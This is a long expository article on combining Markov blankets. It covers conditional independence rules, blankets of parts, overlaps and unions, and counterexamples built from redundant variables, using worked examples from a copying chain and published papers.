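# Combining Markov blankets: unions, overlaps and nested systems

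## What a Markov blanket is, and three senses in which a combined system can have one

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. An observer who knows the blanket's values learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for probabilistic networks, where a variable's blanket is the set of other variables a program has to consult to estimate it. More recently, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have used the idea in biology to describe the boundary of a cell, a brain or an organism.

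Organisms contain cells, and many live in groups, which raises the question of what happens to blankets when systems combine, overlap or sit inside one another. A common claim is that a combined system "need not have a blanket". Whether that is true depends on which of at least three meanings of "have a blanket" is intended.

### Conditional independence, blankets and boundaries

*Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) defines two sets of variables X and Y as conditionally independent given a third set Z if P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z) for all values x and y, and for every z with positive probability. This means that once Z is known, Y carries no further information about X. The usual shorthand is X ⊥ Y | Z.

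An example is a chain of nine variables in which variable 1 is the toss of a fair coin and each later variable copies the one before it, correctly nine times in ten. Each variable depends directly only on its neighbours, but distant variables still carry information about one another. Variables 1 and 4, for instance, agree about 76% of the time. Once variable 2 is known, variable 1 adds no information about variable 4, because it affects variable 4 only through variable 2.

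Variable 2 alone does not screen off the set {3,4,5}. Although the copying runs only from left to right, later copies are evidence about earlier ones. If 2 shows heads, the chance that 4 shows heads is 82%, and learning that 7 also shows heads raises it to 93%. If 2 and 6 both show heads, the chance for 4 is 95%, and learning the values of 1, 7, 8 or 9 does not change it.

*Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (Liu and Liu, 2018) defines a Markov blanket of a set of variables A as a set M of other variables such that A is independent of all remaining variables given M. Those remaining variables are external. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket that stops being one if any variable is removed. In the chain, {2,6} is both a blanket and the boundary of {3,4,5}, and the external variables are 1, 7, 8 and 9. The set {2,6,7} is also a blanket, but 7 is unnecessary. The trivial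 blanket, {1,2,6,7,8,9}, contains every variable outside {3,4,5}, so there are no external variables.

Many writers, including Cohen and Parmentier (2019) in *Two generalizations of Markov blankets*, reserve the word "blanket" for the smallest such set. Readers need to check which definition a paper uses, because "has no blanket" is a much stronger claim under the broad definition than under the narrow one.

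### The rules of conditional independence

Four rules hold for every probability distribution. They do most of the work in proofs about combined blankets.

- Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z. Irrelevance runs both ways.
- Decomposition: if X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z. What is irrelevant as a whole is irrelevant in each part.
- Weak union: if X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | (Z, W). Learning one part of an irrelevant whole does not make the rest relevant.
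- Contraction: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. If Y is irrelevant, and W is still irrelevant after one has learned Y, then the two are irrelevant together.

The converse of decomposition does not hold in general, because a variable can be independent of each of two others separately but not of the two jointly. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, neither result alone gives any information about whether they match, but the two results together determine the answer.

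Weak union implies that a blanket remains a blanket when outside variables are added to it. If {2,6} screens {3,4,5} from 1, 7, 8 and 9, then {2,6,7} screens it from 1, 8 and 9. One can therefore find a boundary in a finite system by starting from the trivial blanket and removing variables one at a time, for as long as what remains is still a blanket. When no single variable can be removed, no group can be either, because by weak union a smaller blanket inside would make some single removal possible.

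The starting point for this procedure depends on the further, seemingly obvious rule that every set is independent of the empty set. Wilson (2013), in *Generating Graphoids from Generalised Conditional Probability*, points out that the other rules do not imply this one, and that without it Markov boundaries need not exist. Ordinary probability always satisfies it.

The fifth rule that proofs rely on is the intersection rule. If X ⊥ Y | (Z, W) and X ⊥ W | (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. In other words, suppose Z is known. If Y adds no information about X once W is also known, and W adds none once Y is also known, then Y and W together add none. The rule holds for every strictly positive distribution, one in which every combination of values has nonzero probability, and it ensures that a set has only one Markov boundary. The copying chain is strictly positive because every string of nine heads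 and tails can occur. The rule can fail when variables determine one another, as they would if the copying were perfect.

The rule holds under weaker conditions than strict positivity. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) requires positivity only among Y, W and Z, not X. Wilson gives a still weaker condition, using a chessboard whose rows are the values of Y and whose columns are the values of W, and keeping only the squares that are possible given Z. The rule holds if, for every value of Z, a rook can travel between any two remaining squares without stopping on a missing one. In Wilson's example, Y and W are a person's height in millimetres, one rounded down and the other rounded to the nearest millimetre. Each figure almost determines the other, but the rook can still reach every possible pair by moving along the staircase they form.

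In the same example, someone who knows one of the two figures learns almost nothing about the person's shoe size from the other. If one treats "almost nothing" as "nothing" in both directions, the intersection rule implies that shoe size is unrelated to height. Ignoring small departures from independence can thus lead to a large error, which is a reason for caution with any blanket estimated from data.

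Researchers once conjectured that the four general rules were complete, meaning that every valid inference about conditional independence would follow from them. Pearl and colleagues report that the mathematician Milan Studený refuted this. Failing to derive a blanket from the rules therefore does not prove that there is none; proving that requires a counterexample.

### Reading a blanket off a graph

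In an undirected graph, where lines join variables that interact directly, the neighbours of a set form a blanket for it. In a directed graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, the blanket consists of the set's parents, its children, and the children's other parents.

The set {3,4,5} has the blanket {2,6} whether the chain is drawn with or without arrows. Without arrows, 2 and 6 are the set's neighbours; with arrows, 2 is its parent and 6 is its child, and 6 has no parent outside the set. {2,6} is therefore a blanket in every distribution that fits the graph. Pearl and colleagues note that such a blanket need not be minimal, since a particular distribution may contain independencies that the graph does not show.

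A variable's Markov blanket includes its children's other parents because knowledge of a common effect links its causes. A simulation by Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, shows how much this can matter. Two chemicals react and diffuse, forming spots that grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson took the average concentration of one chemical in a spot's core as the inside, its average in a ring around the spot as the outside, and the net flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge as the candidate blanket. Without conditioning, inside and outside shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit, but with natural logarithms). Conditioning on the flow raised this by 73%, to 0.130 nats.

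A quantity that looks like a boundary, such as the flow, can be the wrong thing to condition on. The flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so once it is known, the outside value can be inferred from the inside value. When Pearson conditioned on the concentrations at the edge instead, the dependence fell by about a fifth, to 0.061 nats, still far from the zero that a blanket requires. These figures are for one choice of inside, outside and edge, each reduced to an average or a total, so they do not show that the spots have no blankets. A band of the surrounding field about as thick as a spot's radius did screen the spot from what lay beyond.

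### Internal, sensory, active and external states

The biological proposals add structure to the blanket. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) divides the variables of a system and its surroundings into external, sensory, internal and active states. The sensory and active states together form the blanket. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states. Internal states influence active states, which influence external states. Internal states do not directly influence sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active states. Friston's example is a cell, with the surface membrane as the sensory states and the actin filaments of the cell's skeleton as the active states.

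*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes the split into sensory and active states as the smallest division that lets the blanket influence both sides while inside and outside stay conditionally independent. The copying chain partly fits this scheme. If {3,4,5} are the internal states, 2 is sensory and 6 is active, but the chain lacks the return path by which an organism's actions change what it later senses.

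According to Friston's free energy principle, which builds on this partition, a persisting system with such a blanket acts as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations. *The Markov blankets of life* extends the idea to nested systems with "Markov blankets of Markov blankets".

Sparse coupling, the absence of direct influence between certain variables in the equations of motion, is different from conditional independence, which is a property of a probability distribution. The 2022 paper argues that the right pattern of sparse coupling guarantees a blanket, but this has to be proved, and its assumptions need checking in each case. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, makes a related distinction. They call the statistical notion a "Pearl blanket" and regard it as a feature of a model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a boundary in the world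 between an organism and its surroundings, and in their view it needs assumptions that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not supply.

They also observe that someone has to choose the inside before a blanket can be identified. In the simulated "primordial soup" of Friston's 2013 paper, the procedure takes the eight most densely coupled elements as internal, then traces their parents, children and the children's other parents. In the chain, choosing {4} instead of {3,4,5} as the inside changes the boundary to {3,5}. Papers also differ on where the children's other parents belong in the fourfold scheme. Bruineberg and colleagues find that some sort them into sensory or active states, while others leave them out.

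The blanket of a combined system depends on whether each component system is taken to include its own blanket. By definition, a set never includes its own Markov blanket, but Friston counts the internal states and their blanket together as the biological system, much as one counts the membrane as part of the cell. Suppose the interiors {3} and {5} have blankets {2,4} and {4,6}. The union of the interiors is {3,5}, and its blanket {2,4,6} includes variable 4, which sits between them. If each system includes its blanket, the two systems are {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, which overlap in 4. Their union is {2,3,4,5,6}, and its blanket is {1,7}. Both results are correct because they are blankets of different sets.

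### Three questions about a combined system

Suppose two sets each have a blanket, and someone combines them, for instance by taking their union. Does the result have a blanket?

A combined system always has at least one Markov blanket, because every set of variables has the trivial blanket. This is uninformative, since the same is true of variables picked at random.

A stricter requirement is that the combined set have a blanket that leaves something external, and only some unions meet it. The union of {3,4,5} and {7} does, because its blanket {2,6,8} leaves 1 and 9 external. The union of {2,5} and {8} does not, although each set meets the requirement separately. The set {2,5} has the blanket {1,3,4,6}, with 7, 8 and 9 external, and {8} has the blanket {7,9}, with six variables external. But every remaining variable in the chain is adjacent to a member of {2,5,8}, so the union has only the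 trivial blanket, which leaves nothing external. If the chain had a tenth variable at the end, 10 would be external, so the answer depends partly on how much of the surroundings the model includes.

One can also ask whether the combined set has the blanket one would predict from its parts. This additive blanket is the union of the two parts' blankets, minus any members of the parts themselves. For example, {3,4,5} has the blanket {2,6} and {5,6,7} has the blanket {4,8}. The union of these blankets is {2,4,6,8}, and removing 4 and 6, which belong to the original sets, leaves {2,8}, the correct blanket for the combined set. Liu and Liu prove that the prediction holds under a condition somewhat weaker than the full intersection rule. Every strictly positive distribution meets this condition, but it can fail when variables determine one another.

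Even when the predicted blanket is correct, there may be no external variables left. For {2,5} and {8}, the additive blanket {1,3,4,6,7,9} is correct, but together with the combined set it takes up the whole chain. The claim that a combined system "need not have a blanket" is therefore false if it means any blanket. It is true if it means a blanket with variables outside it, because the combined set may touch too much of the system to leave any. It is also true if it means the predicted blanket, because redundancy among the variables can make the prediction wrong.

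## Why every part of a blanketed system, and every overlap of two, has a blanket

Suppose a system A has a blanket S that leaves the variables R external, so that A ⊥ R | S. Pick any part of A and call it B. Since A consists of B and the rest of A, the same statement reads R ⊥ (B, rest of A) | S. Weak union then moves the rest of A into the condition:

R ⊥ B | (S, rest of A).

The old blanket and the rest of A therefore form a blanket for B, and R stays external. The proof uses only symmetry and weak union, so it holds even when variables determine one another.

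In the copying chain, {3,4,5} has the blanket {2,6}, with 1, 7, 8 and 9 external. Its part {3,5} inherits the blanket {2,4,6}, and its part {4} inherits {2,3,5,6}. Both inherited blankets leave the same four variables external. An inherited blanket can be larger than necessary. For {4}, the neighbours 3 and 5 would be enough.

The overlap of two systems is a part of each, so it inherits a blanket from each. For example, {3,4,5} and {5,6,7} overlap in {5}, which inherits {2,3,4,6} from the first and {4,6,7,8} from the second. An overlap of two blanketed systems therefore always has a blanket, contrary to the claim that it "need not have a blanket". This holds even if a blanket must leave something external, as long as at least one of the two systems has such a blanket.

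### Why inheritance does not pick out natural parts

The result covers every part, however arbitrary. Suppose A is the interior of a cell and S is its membrane. The left half of the interior has a blanket made up of the membrane and the right half, and the cell's surroundings are external to that left half. A handful of molecules picked at random from the interior also has a blanket, made up of the membrane and the rest of the interior.

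In the notebook entry *Biological Order, or Levels of Organization* (1998), the statistician Cosma Shalizi raises a similar problem about the textbook hierarchy of spatial levels in life. Spatial containment alone does not exclude an item made of half a liver and some lung, and Shalizi suspects that the usual hierarchy tacitly excludes it by requiring items to be autonomous. Markov blankets do not exclude it either. If the body has a blanket, then half a liver with some lung has one too, consisting of the body's blanket plus all the other tissue in the body. Shalizi would instead group parts that interact more strongly with one another than with the outside, which is one of several possible rules for choosing among candidate boundaries.

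Half a cell can also meet the rules of Friston's scheme, which divides the blanket into sensory and active states. Suppose a whole cell satisfies those rules, and count the right half of its interior among the active states of the left half. External states do not directly influence the right half, and the left half does not directly influence the sensory states, because both halves were internal to the cell. So the left half, with its enlarged set of active states, also satisfies the rules.

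An inherited blanket separates the part from the surroundings of the whole, but not from the rest of the whole, which is included in the blanket. The smaller the part, the larger its inherited blanket. For a single molecule in a cell, the blanket consists of the membrane and everything else in the cell.

### A smaller blanket for the overlap

We would expect the overlap {5} to have the blanket {4,6}, which is smaller than either inherited blanket. To see when this expectation is right in general, let A′ be a second system with blanket S′ and external variables R′. Every variable lies in A, S or R, and also in A′, S′ or R′, which gives the nine cells shown in the table for the chain.

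| | in A′ = {5,6,7} | in S′ = {4,8} | in R′ = {1,2,3,9} |
|---|---|---|---|
| in A = {3,4,5} | AA′ (the overlap): 5 | AS′: 4 | AR′: 3 |
| in S = {2,6} | SA′: 6 | SS′: none | SR′: 2 |
| in R = {1,7,8,9} | RA′: 7 | RS′: 8 | RR′: 1, 9 |

The predicted blanket, M, consists of the cells AS′, SA′ and SS′, which contain the variables in the blanket of one system and in the inside or blanket of the other. D denotes the overlap, L denotes AR′ and SR′ together, L′ denotes RA′ and RS′ together, and O denotes RR′, the variables external to both systems. In the chain, M is {4,6}, L is {2,3}, L′ is {7,8} and O is {1,9}.

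1. The overlap is a part of A, so it inherits a blanket from A. In the new letters, that blanket is M with L, and D ⊥ (L′, O) | (M, L).
2. The overlap is also a part of A′, from which it inherits M with L′. Hence D ⊥ (L, O) | (M, L′).
3. Decomposition drops O from both statements, leaving D ⊥ L′ | (M, L) and D ⊥ L | (M, L′). The intersection rule combines these into D ⊥ (L, L′) | M.
4. Weak union applied to the statement in step 1 gives D ⊥ O | (M, L, L′). Contraction joins this to the result of step 3: D ⊥ (L, L′, O) | M.

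So M is a blanket of the overlap, and everything outside the overlap and M is external. M is the intersection of the two inherited blankets.

Only step 3 needs more than the four general rules, and strict positivity is enough for it. When the values of the variables in M are fixed, the statement from A implies that changing L′ alone doesn't change the probabilities for D, and the statement from A′ implies the same for changing L alone. Strict positivity makes every combination of values of L and L′ possible, so we can get from any combination to any other by changing L and then L′. The probabilities for D are therefore the same for every combination.

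A shorter proof works for strictly positive distributions. In these, a variable's blankets are exactly the sets that contain its unique Markov boundary, according to *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). If we treat the overlap as a single variable with many values, both inherited blankets contain its boundary. Their intersection therefore contains it too, so M is a blanket.

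Xu and colleagues prove a parallel result for sets of variables that are sufficient to predict an outcome's mean, but such sets can be too small to be blankets. In one of their examples, one variable sets the outcome's mean and another affects only its spread. The first variable is enough to predict the mean, but the Markov boundary contains both. Someone who tested a proposed blanket only by squared prediction error would not notice that the second variable was missing.

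If A′ lies inside A, their overlap is A′, and the formula gives M as the part of S′ that lies in A or S. Under the intersection rule, an organelle inside a cell therefore never needs a blanket that reaches beyond the cell's blanket. For example, if {3,4,5} has blanket {2,6} and someone proposes {3,5,8} as a blanket for {4}, they can remove 8 because it is in neither {3,4,5} nor {2,6}.

M need not be the smallest blanket, even when S and S′ are. The sets {4,7} and {4,8} have the boundaries {3,5,6,8} and {3,5,7,9}. For their overlap, {4}, the formula gives {3,5,7,8}. It includes 7 and 8 because each belongs to one system and borders a member of the other, but neither is needed to blanket {4}, whose boundary is {3,5}.

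### Where the smaller blanket fails

Let U be a fair coin, U′ an exact duplicate of it, and X a copy of U that is correct 90% of the time. Once U is known, U′ gives no further information about X, so {U} is a blanket of X. Likewise, {U′} is a blanket of X. Now let both systems be {X}, the first with blanket {U} and the second with blanket {U′}. Their overlap is {X}, and M is empty because neither coin lies in the inside or blanket of both systems. If M were a blanket of X, X would be independent of the coins. It isn't, because seeing either coin raises the chance of guessing X correctly from 50% to 90%.

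The example also works when the two systems are different sets. Adding an unrelated coin V to one system and another, V′, to the other makes them different, and M is still empty. The overlap keeps its inherited blankets, {U,V} and {U′,V′}, each of which leaves two variables external. Only the prediction of a smaller blanket fails, because U and U′ can take only two of the four combinations of values, so neither coin can change while the other stays the same.

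Liu and Liu prove that the intersection rule holds if and only if there is no information equivalence. Two sets of variables are information equivalent about a third when each is informative about it but adds nothing once the other is known. For the nine cells, this means that M is a blanket of the overlap if and only if L and L′ are not information equivalent about the overlap given M. Duplication elsewhere in the system does not prevent M from being a blanket of the overlap.

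The intersection rule usually fails when two variables duplicate each other. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, considers three binary variables, two of which are always equal or always opposite. Almost every such distribution violates the rule. The exceptions include distributions in which the third variable is independent of the other two, so neither duplicate carries any information about it.

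Exact duplicates are not required. Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, gives an example with three continuous variables:

- The first is a random number between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1.
- The second is the first plus an error of at most 0.3.
- The third is close to 10 if the second is positive and close to 0 if it is negative.

The first two numbers always have the same sign, though neither determines the other, and the third depends on them only through that sign. Once either of the first two is known, the other adds no information about the third, so the intersection rule fails. The possible pairs of values form two regions, and the rook in Wilson's chessboard test could not move between them. Peters shows that when the probability density is continuous, the rule holds for every third variable exactly when no regions are separated in this way.

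Within each region the rule still holds. In the example, once the sign is known, the exact numbers give no more information about the third variable. Boege states more generally that if each of two discrete variables makes the other redundant, the information one can compute from either of them alone is enough to screen off both. The overlap M therefore works as a blanket if one adds the information that L and L′ share given M. That information may not be a variable on the original list. In Peters's example it is the sign, which both numbers reveal but which isn't one of the three variables. A blanket made only of listed variables has to include enough of L or L′ to recover this information, and adding all of either one to M gives back an inherited blanket.

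Some evidence suggests that this matters in biology. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, construct an example with three genes, here labelled g, h and k, and a trait such as a disease. Both {g,k} and {h,k} are Markov boundaries of the trait, although g and h do not determine each other. Their overlap, {k}, is not a blanket. The local pathway around the trait includes g but not h, so an analyst who found {h,k} would put the boundary in the wrong place.

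Statnikov and Aliferis tested whether such multiplicity is just an effect of small samples, using 300 to 30,000 samples of data simulated to resemble real gene-expression measurements. The number of gene sets that predicted the trait equally well fell at first, then stayed between 160 and 644 from 4,500 samples on. The result does not establish that these sets are exactly equivalent, because very slight differences between them could go undetected even at 30,000 samples. Such differences hardly matter, though, to someone estimating boundaries from data. Kraus, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults*, accordingly used algorithms that look for every Markov boundary of survival, with 828 small RNA molecules and 186 clinical features among the candidates.

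### What bounds a part when only some variables are in view

The arguments above rely on all the variables being available, but a biologist usually measures only some of them. Cohen and Parmentier define the blanket of a set B in a chosen set C as the smallest part of C that makes B independent of the rest of C, in every distribution that fits the graph. In their example, a variable t has the ordinary blanket {u,v}. The set C contains u and w but not v, and the blanket of t in C is {u,w}. The variable w is included because v is missing from C, and it would add no information about t if both u and v were known.

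They prove that this blanket always exists and is unique. A member of C belongs to it if the graph does not separate that member from B given all the other members of C, so one can find the blanket by checking the members one at a time. The duplicate coins do not contradict uniqueness. If the graph joins U′ to U and U to X, then {U} screens X in every distribution that fits the graph, but {U′} does so only when the coins are perfect copies.

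The blanket of B in C need not consist of B's neighbours. If only 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9 are available in the chain, the blanket of {4} among them is {2,7}, although neither 2 nor 7 is a neighbour of 4. In the full chain, {2,7} is not a blanket of {4}. When 2 and 7 both show heads, the chance that 4 shows heads is 93%, and learning that 3 and 5 also show heads raises it to 99%. Liu and Liu suggest this kind of check for missing data, where one finds a boundary among the remaining variables and then tests whether it is still a blanket once the missing ones are restored.

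Cohen and Parmentier also show that adding variables to those in view leaves the blanket of B unchanged exactly when the graph separates the added variables from B given those already in view. If only 2 and 7 are in view, the blanket of {4} is {2,7}. Adding 9 makes no difference, but adding 5 changes the blanket to {2,5}.

For the parts of a blanketed system, this gives a simpler answer than inheritance does. Suppose an observer can see the blanket S and the external variables R but nothing else inside A. By decomposition, A ⊥ R | S implies B ⊥ R | S for every part B. To this observer, half a cell has the same blanket as the whole cell, which is the membrane or some part of it. The other half of the interior is part of the blanket only when the observer can see it.

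Sometimes we need to separate B from only one other set, rather than from everything around it. For this, Cohen and Parmentier define the blanket of B in the direction of that set. Among the sets that separate the two and contain no unnecessary variables, it is the one nearest to B. In the chain, the blanket of {4} in the direction of {9} is {5}. Variable 3 is not included because it lies on the other side of 4.

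## When the union of two blanketed systems has a blanket

The union of two systems does not inherit a blanket the way an overlap does, because it is not a part of either system. The natural candidate is the additive blanket, which consists of the two blankets joined, minus any members of the systems. Liu and Liu prove that the additive blanket works unless the two systems carry the same information about what lies outside them. Where it fails, the union may have another blanket that leaves something external, or only the trivial one.

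### Why blankets usually add

As before, A has blanket S and external variables R, A′ has S′ and R′, D is the overlap, and O contains the variables external to both systems. N denotes the additive blanket, E the members of A outside A′, and E′ the members of A′ outside A. For {3,4,5} and {5,6,7} in the copying chain, N is {2,8}, D is {5}, E is {3,4}, E′ is {6,7} and O is {1,9}.

1. A is independent of R given S. Weak union moves all of R except O into the condition, which then consists of N and E′. So A ⊥ O | (N, E′).
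2. The same argument for A′ gives A′ ⊥ O | (N, E).
3. By decomposition, E ⊥ O | (N, E′) and E′ ⊥ O | (N, E). The intersection rule combines these into (E, E′) ⊥ O | N.
4. Weak union applied to step 1 gives D ⊥ O | (N, E, E′), and contraction adds D to the result of step 3. The whole union is therefore independent of O given N.

The first, second and fourth steps hold in every distribution. The additive blanket therefore fails exactly when E and E′ are information equivalent about O given N. If the two systems share no members, E and E′ are the systems themselves.

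Liu and Liu make a slightly stronger assumption, which they call "local intersection". It rules out information equivalence between two parts of the union with respect to variables outside it, which step 3 needs. It also rules out information equivalence between two sets of outside variables with respect to the union, which guarantees that the union has only one Markov boundary.

Under this assumption, boundaries also add. Suppose A and A′ each have a single boundary, and take any blanket of the union. By weak union, that blanket and E′ together form a blanket of A, so together they contain A's boundary. The union's blanket must then include every member of A's boundary outside A′ and, likewise, every member of the boundary of A′ outside A. These members make up the whole additive blanket, so none of them is unnecessary. The predicted blanket of an overlap, however, can have unnecessary members.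 For {4,7} and {4,8}, it has two, although the additive blanket of the union, {3,5,6,9}, is the union's boundary.

Liu and Liu illustrate the theorem with ALARM, a standard test network from medical monitoring with 37 variables and 46 arrows. If the graph displays every independence in the distribution, variable 22 has a boundary of seven variables and variable 23 a boundary of six. Each variable belongs to the other's boundary, so multiplying two separate predictions does not give their joint probability. The boundaries share two members, so joining them and dropping 22 and 23 leaves a blanket of nine variables. The other 26 variables are external, so a patient record missing some of those readings is as good as a complete one for predicting the pair. Adding variable 21, which has a boundary of five, to the pair increases the blanket to only ten variables.

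In *A hybrid algorithm for Bayesian network structure learning*, Gasse, Aussem and Elghazel (2015) had already linked the boundaries of single variables to joint boundaries, but only for distributions where the graph shows every independence. Liu and Liu's condition is weaker and concerns only the union and its surroundings.

### When one system lies outside the other's blanket

Liu and Liu show that, in the common case where no member of A belongs to the blanket of A′ or no member of A′ belongs to the blanket of A, the additive blanket works in every distribution.

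Suppose no member of A belongs to S′. Then N contains all of S′, and because S′ screens A′ from everything else, A′ ⊥ O | N. Step 1 of the proof above, followed by weak union, gives E ⊥ O | (N, A′). Contraction combines these two statements, so the intersection rule isn't needed.

Two cells whose interiors interact with their surroundings only through their membranes fit this case. Neither interior is part of the other cell's membrane, so the two membranes together form a blanket for the two interiors, no matter how much one cell duplicates the other. In the chain, the interiors {3} and {5}, with blankets {2,4} and {4,6}, are an example. The result is no longer guaranteed if the membrane counts as part of the cell and the two cells touch. For example, {2,3,4} has the blanket {1,5} and {5,6,7} has the blanket {4,8}, so each contains a member of the other's blanket. The additive blanket {1,8}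 is still correct, but only because the chain contains no duplicates.

The distinction matters more when blankets are only approximate, as they are in any real data. Call the leak of a blanket the mutual information, in bits, between the inside and the external variables once the blanket is known. An exact blanket has a leak of zero. The chain rule for mutual information,

I(X; Y, W | Z) = I(X; Y | Z) + I(X; W | Z, Y),

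shows what each rule does to a leak. Decomposition and weak union can only reduce it, and contraction adds two leaks together. *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (2018) uses the same reasoning to show that an inference of this kind survives small violations of its premises. If one system lies outside the other's blanket, then, the leak of the union is at most the sum of the two leaks. Systems with leaks of 0.01 and 0.02 bits have a union with a leak of at most 0.03.

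### Where redundancy breaks the additive blanket

The three coins that were a counterexample to the rule for overlaps (U, its exact duplicate U′ and the noisy copy X) are also a counterexample to the rule for unions. {U} has the blanket {U′}, and {U′} has the blanket {U}, with X external in both cases. The additive blanket of {U,U′} is empty, because both of its candidates belong to the union. An empty blanket would require the union to be independent of X, but seeing U and U′ reduces the uncertainty about X from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the union and X share 0.53 bits. X is the only other variable, so the union has only the trivial blanket {X}.

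Each of the two coins has only one Markov boundary here, so checking that the separate boundaries are unique would not reveal the problem. The problem comes from the information the two systems share. Each one screens off the other from X, but once they are merged, nothing separates the pair from X.

For two systems without common members, a formula that Liu and Liu derive on the way to another theorem gives the size of the leak exactly:

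leak of N = I(A; A′ | N) − I(A; A′ | N, O).

This is the information the two systems share given N, minus the information they share given both N and the external variables. The coins share 1 bit, and 0.47 bits remain once X is known, so the difference is again 0.53 bits.

Liu and Liu give an example in which neither system determines the other and their union still has a useful blanket. The example has four variables, here labelled a, b, c and d.

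- a is 1 or 2 with probability 0.3 each, and 3 with probability 0.4.
- b is 3 whenever a is 3. Otherwise it is 1 or 2, and the probability of a 1 is 0.4 if a is 1 and 0.8 if a is 2.
- c is 1 whenever a is 1 or 2. If a is 3, c is 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1.
- d depends only on c. It is 1 if c is 1 and 2 if c is 2. If c is 3, d is 1 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3.

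Each of a and b reveals whether a is 3, and c depends on them only through that fact. So {b} is a blanket of {a}, {a} is a blanket of {b}, and the additive blanket of {a,b} is empty. The leak is 0.97 bits, which is the entire uncertainty about whether a is 3, because c also reveals this. The formula gives the same value, since a and b share 1.046 bits at the start and 0.075 once c and d are known. Adding c to the empty blanket removes the leak because d depends on a and b only through c, so {a,b} has the blanket {c}, with d external.

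Boege's result on variables that make each other redundant implies that the leak cannot exceed the uncertainty, given N, about the facts that each system determines on its own. In the coin example, the shared fact is the toss, which carries 1 bit of information, of which 0.53 bits leak. In Liu and Liu's example, the shared fact is whether a is 3, and all of that information leaks.

Neither failure occurs if one reads both blankets off the same graph. In Liu and Liu's example, arrows run from a to b, from a to c and from c to d. In this graph, a has the blanket {b,c} and b has the blanket {a}, so the additive rule correctly yields {c}. This works for any graph that fits the distribution, because the neighbours of a union are the neighbours of its parts, minus the parts themselves. The error arises when one drops c from a's blanket, because a alone does not need it, and then combines the trimmed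 blankets. Most algorithms for finding Markov boundaries return trimmed blankets.

### Near-duplicates

Strict positivity rules out these failures, but in practice, rounding a small dependence to zero can bring them back. Suppose U′ now copies U with an error of one in a thousand, while X copies U as before. Every combination of values is possible, so the intersection rule holds, and the boundary of {U} is {U′,X}. Once U′ is known, X adds only 0.0025 bits about U. Anyone who rounds this to zero will take {U′} as the blanket of {U} and again predict an empty blanket for the union. That prediction misses 0.53 bits, about 200 times the amount rounded away, and the ratio grows without limit as the copying error in U′ shrinks.

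*Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2023) shows more generally, using its own strictly positive distribution, that a violation of the rule's conclusion can exceed any constant multiple of the violations of its premises. Small leaks in two systems therefore don't guarantee a small leak in their union.

For separate systems, the chain rule implies that the leak of the union is at most the sum of the two leaks plus I(A; A′ | N), the information that the systems share given the additive blanket. So if two systems have small leaks and share little information given that blanket, their union also has a small leak. The risky unions are those of systems that largely duplicate each other, as do many pairs one might want to combine in biology, such as sister cells.

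A similar term appears when one measures information by the length of computer programs instead of by probabilities. In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) calls a function weakly dependent on an input if some simple property of that input determines the output. If the function depends weakly on each of two inputs, it depends weakly on both together, up to the information that the inputs share. Without the term for shared information, a bound still exists, but the best one grows faster than any computable function.

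Redundancy among the outside variables does less damage. *Multi-Target Markov Boundary Discovery* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from meteorology. Three signs predict a tornado equally well: falling pressure at sea level, winds converging near the ground, and winds diverging at the top of the atmosphere. Only the pressure is needed to predict extreme rain. If an analyst finds the converging winds as the boundary for tornadoes and the pressure as the boundary for rain, the additive blanket contains both. That blanket is correct but larger than necessary, because the pressure alone is enough for both targets.

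### Repairing the blanket

Liu and Liu call a set of variables that turns a failed additive blanket into a working one a "Markov blanket supplementary". In their example it is {c}. The set {c,d} would also qualify, but it has an unnecessary member. They prove that three other descriptions pick out the same sets:

- Adding the set to N reduces the information that the two systems share as far as any choice of outside variables can.
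- Given N, the set carries as much information about the union as any set of outside variables can.
- N and the set together form a blanket for one of the systems when the other is left out of the model.

The last description makes the search practical. The variable a masks everything that b shares with the outside. Once a is removed, the blanket of {b} among the remaining variables is {c}, the missing piece. The task is then to find a blanket for a single system with some variables removed, a problem that Cohen and Parmentier treat for graphs.

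Liu and Liu's algorithm starts from N and looks for the outside variable most strongly associated with A′, given everything chosen so far and ignoring A. It repeats this step until no remaining variable adds information about A′, then drops any additions that later ones have made redundant. Finally, it must test each variable in N against the whole union, because a variable irrelevant to A′ may be essential to A. In the example with a, b, c and d, it picks c first, finds that d adds nothing, and stops with {c}. For three or more systems, the algorithm combines two and then adds the others one at a time.

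One could instead treat the union as a single large variable and search for its blanket directly. Liu and Liu compared the two approaches on simulated data from six networks of 200 to 801 variables, with between two and eight target variables. Their stepwise method was more accurate for every network and every number of targets. Its accuracy declined gently as the number of targets rose, while the direct search's accuracy dropped quickly. They also compared the approaches on a real data set with 1,618 variables, merging five two-valued variables into one target with 32 values. Classifiers using the blanket from the stepwise method reached an average balanced accuracy of 91.4%, against 86.8% for the direct search. Balanced accuracy gives rare values the same weight as common ones. These results concern prediction, and a set can predict well without being an exact blanket.

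### Synergy

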